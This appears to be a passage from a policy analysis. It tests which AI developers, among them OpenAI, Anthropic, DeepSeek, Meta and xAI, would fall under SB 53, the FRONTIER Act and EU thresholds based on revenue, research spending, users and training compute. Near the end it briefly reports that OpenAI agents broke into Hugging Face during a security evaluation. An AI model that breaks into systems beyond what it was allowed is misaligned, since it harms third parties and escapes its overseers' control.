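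| Character.AI | Probably not | Probably not / probably not | Probably not / probably not | Probably not | Probably none / probably none | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | Probably not | Probably not / probably not | ? / probably not | Probably not | Probably none / probably none | Not designated | Probably |

The five largest companies pass the revenue and research spending tests by wide margins. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 26 times the $500 million threshold, and its research spending was 19 times the $1 billion threshold. A legislature could triple both thresholds and still cover OpenAI and Anthropic under either test. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act as saying the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. That is probably true of its heavier duties, but SB 53's revenue test also covers these companies. The five therefore give little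 reason to prefer one test over another, since the choice affects only the other seven developers.

### Laboratories with funds but few sales

Safe Superintelligence passes neither the revenue test nor the user tests. It can afford a large training run. At the 2026 prices calculated earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost between $57 million and $192 million, so $3 billion would pay for at least 15 such runs. But the size of its largest run is not public.

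The amount a company has raised is only a rough upper limit on its spending. If Safe Superintelligence had raised no more than $3 billion, it could not spend over $1 billion a year for three years. It could also pass the Carnegie proposal's spending test one year and fail it the next with the same model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, none of this matters as long as the company sells nothing, because it would have the base duties at most.

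Thinking Machines is a less certain case because it has a product, a service that helps developers fine-tune open models. If it had trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion, it would move from the base tier to the large tier once its three-year revenue passed $50 million. That revenue could come entirely from fine-tuning other developers' models, but it would still determine whether the company's own frontier model needed a safety framework.

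### Cheap models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral pose the opposite problem because they have products and users but probably no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the rough estimate above, the computing for Kimi K3 would have cost $10 million to $33 million at 2026 prices. Moonshot could have trained three such models for less than $100 million.

Mistral's position is similar. Its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion parameters for each token. Training it with 10²⁶ operations would have required about 400 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as Moonshot used for K2.

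DeepSeek could exceed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold even if it earned nothing from AI. Its founder also controls the hedge fund that financed it, and the law adds together the revenue of companies with the same controller, so the fund's fees would count toward DeepSeek's total. Without a frontier model, however, DeepSeek would have no duties under the law.

Of the six tests based on money or users, the only one that all three companies probably meet is the threshold of one million monthly users in California's law on labelling images, video and audio. That law does not require developers to test whether an open model can help someone make a weapon, although open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

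A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably include Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic's proposal would cover Moonshot only if the company also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. IT之家 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believed Anthropic trained models more efficiently.

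### Many users and little revenue

Character.AI has about 20 times as many monthly users as California's labelling threshold requires, but probably earns far less than $500 million, because most people use chatbots without paying. In 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 was about $14.50 for each of those weekly users. A company earning the same amount per user would need about 34 million weekly users to reach $500 million.

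Anthropic earns most of its money from a small number of customers. Sacra reports that 11,900 customers brought in $26.1 billion over the year to September 2026, an average of $2.2 million each. At that average, about 230 customers would put a company over SB 53's revenue threshold, far fewer than any user test requires.

These business customers also make Anthropic's reach hard to measure. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A bank might buy Claude this way and offer it to millions of its own customers, who would not appear among Anthropic's 40 million. That figure is also a worldwide count over a whole year, so it doesn't show whether Claude has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

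A single contract may once have pushed Character.AI's annual revenue past $500 million. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology and hire its founders. If Character.AI recorded even a fifth of that as revenue, it would have met the revenue test for 2025 and probably fallen below it again for 2026. Without a frontier model, it would not have had duties under SB 53 in either year.

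Midjourney's revenue may have passed $500 million since the 2023 estimate, but SB 53 might not apply to the company even if it did a much larger training run. The law covers only general-purpose models, and a model that only makes images may not count as one.

Whether Google, Meta and xAI meet the EU test depends on which service one counts. The European Commission has designated Google Search, Facebook, Instagram and X, all of which include AI features. It had not designated the separate Gemini app by early November 2026, even though the app had more than a billion monthly users worldwide.

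### Verdicts that changed in two years

Anthropic was already a leading developer at the start of 2025, but it would have fallen below SB 53's revenue threshold if the law had been in force then. Its revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, so it earned about $380 million in 2024. It would have had at most the lighter duties until January 2026, unless an affiliate's revenue had lifted it over the threshold.

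Anthropic might also have fallen below the cost floor. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its new model in February 2025, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a quotation from Mollick on Simon Willison's website. The $1 billion spending test would probably have covered Anthropic, because its computing bill for 2024 was about $2.4 billion and only about 41% of that needed to go to research.

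Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Its total revenue since the start of 2024 passed the $5 billion threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier in early January 2026. If 60% of its computing bill went on research, that alone passed the tier's $10 billion threshold for research spending around late May. Including salaries and other research costs would make that date earlier. OpenAI probably passed both thresholds in early 2025.

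ChatGPT's result under the EU's user threshold changed even faster. The number of people using its search function rose from a quarter of the threshold to well over twice the threshold in about a year.

xAI became easier to classify after it joined SpaceX, whose revenue was already far above $500 million. It can now also pass the revenue tests as a landlord. At the full rate of $15 billion a year, Anthropic's rent for data-centre capacity would bring xAI $5 billion in four months, even if xAI didn't sell a single chatbot subscription. The FRONTIER Act could also count the same chips towards two companies' spending, once when xAI bought them for its own research and again when Anthropic rented them.

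### Verdicts that depend on one uncertain figure

Of the twelve developers, Meta has the widest gap between its wealth and its published training compute. It easily passes the revenue and research spending tests, but its largest published training run, for Llama 3.1 in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If Meta has never trained a larger model, it would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. By the end of 2025 it had enough chips to train a much larger model, so it may well have trained one.

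The cost of the Llama run is also debatable. By the earlier formula, it would take 27 million H100-hours, which would cost $177 million at the average rental price in late 2023 and $75 million at the price in March 2026. SB 1047 would have used the price at the start of training, so whether the run met the cost test could depend on when Meta began. The joint test would still have excluded the model because of its compute.

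Anthropic is more likely to be covered, but that still depends on guesses. Nesov discusses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 model, which is less than a quarter of the LessWrong estimate for Mythos. Both figures are above SB 53's threshold, so Anthropic would fall outside the law only if both were far too high.

A rule that covers a company may still not cover the model that causes trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied only on the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. This suggests that the models involved were trained with fewer operations, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic had no access to other developers' training figures.
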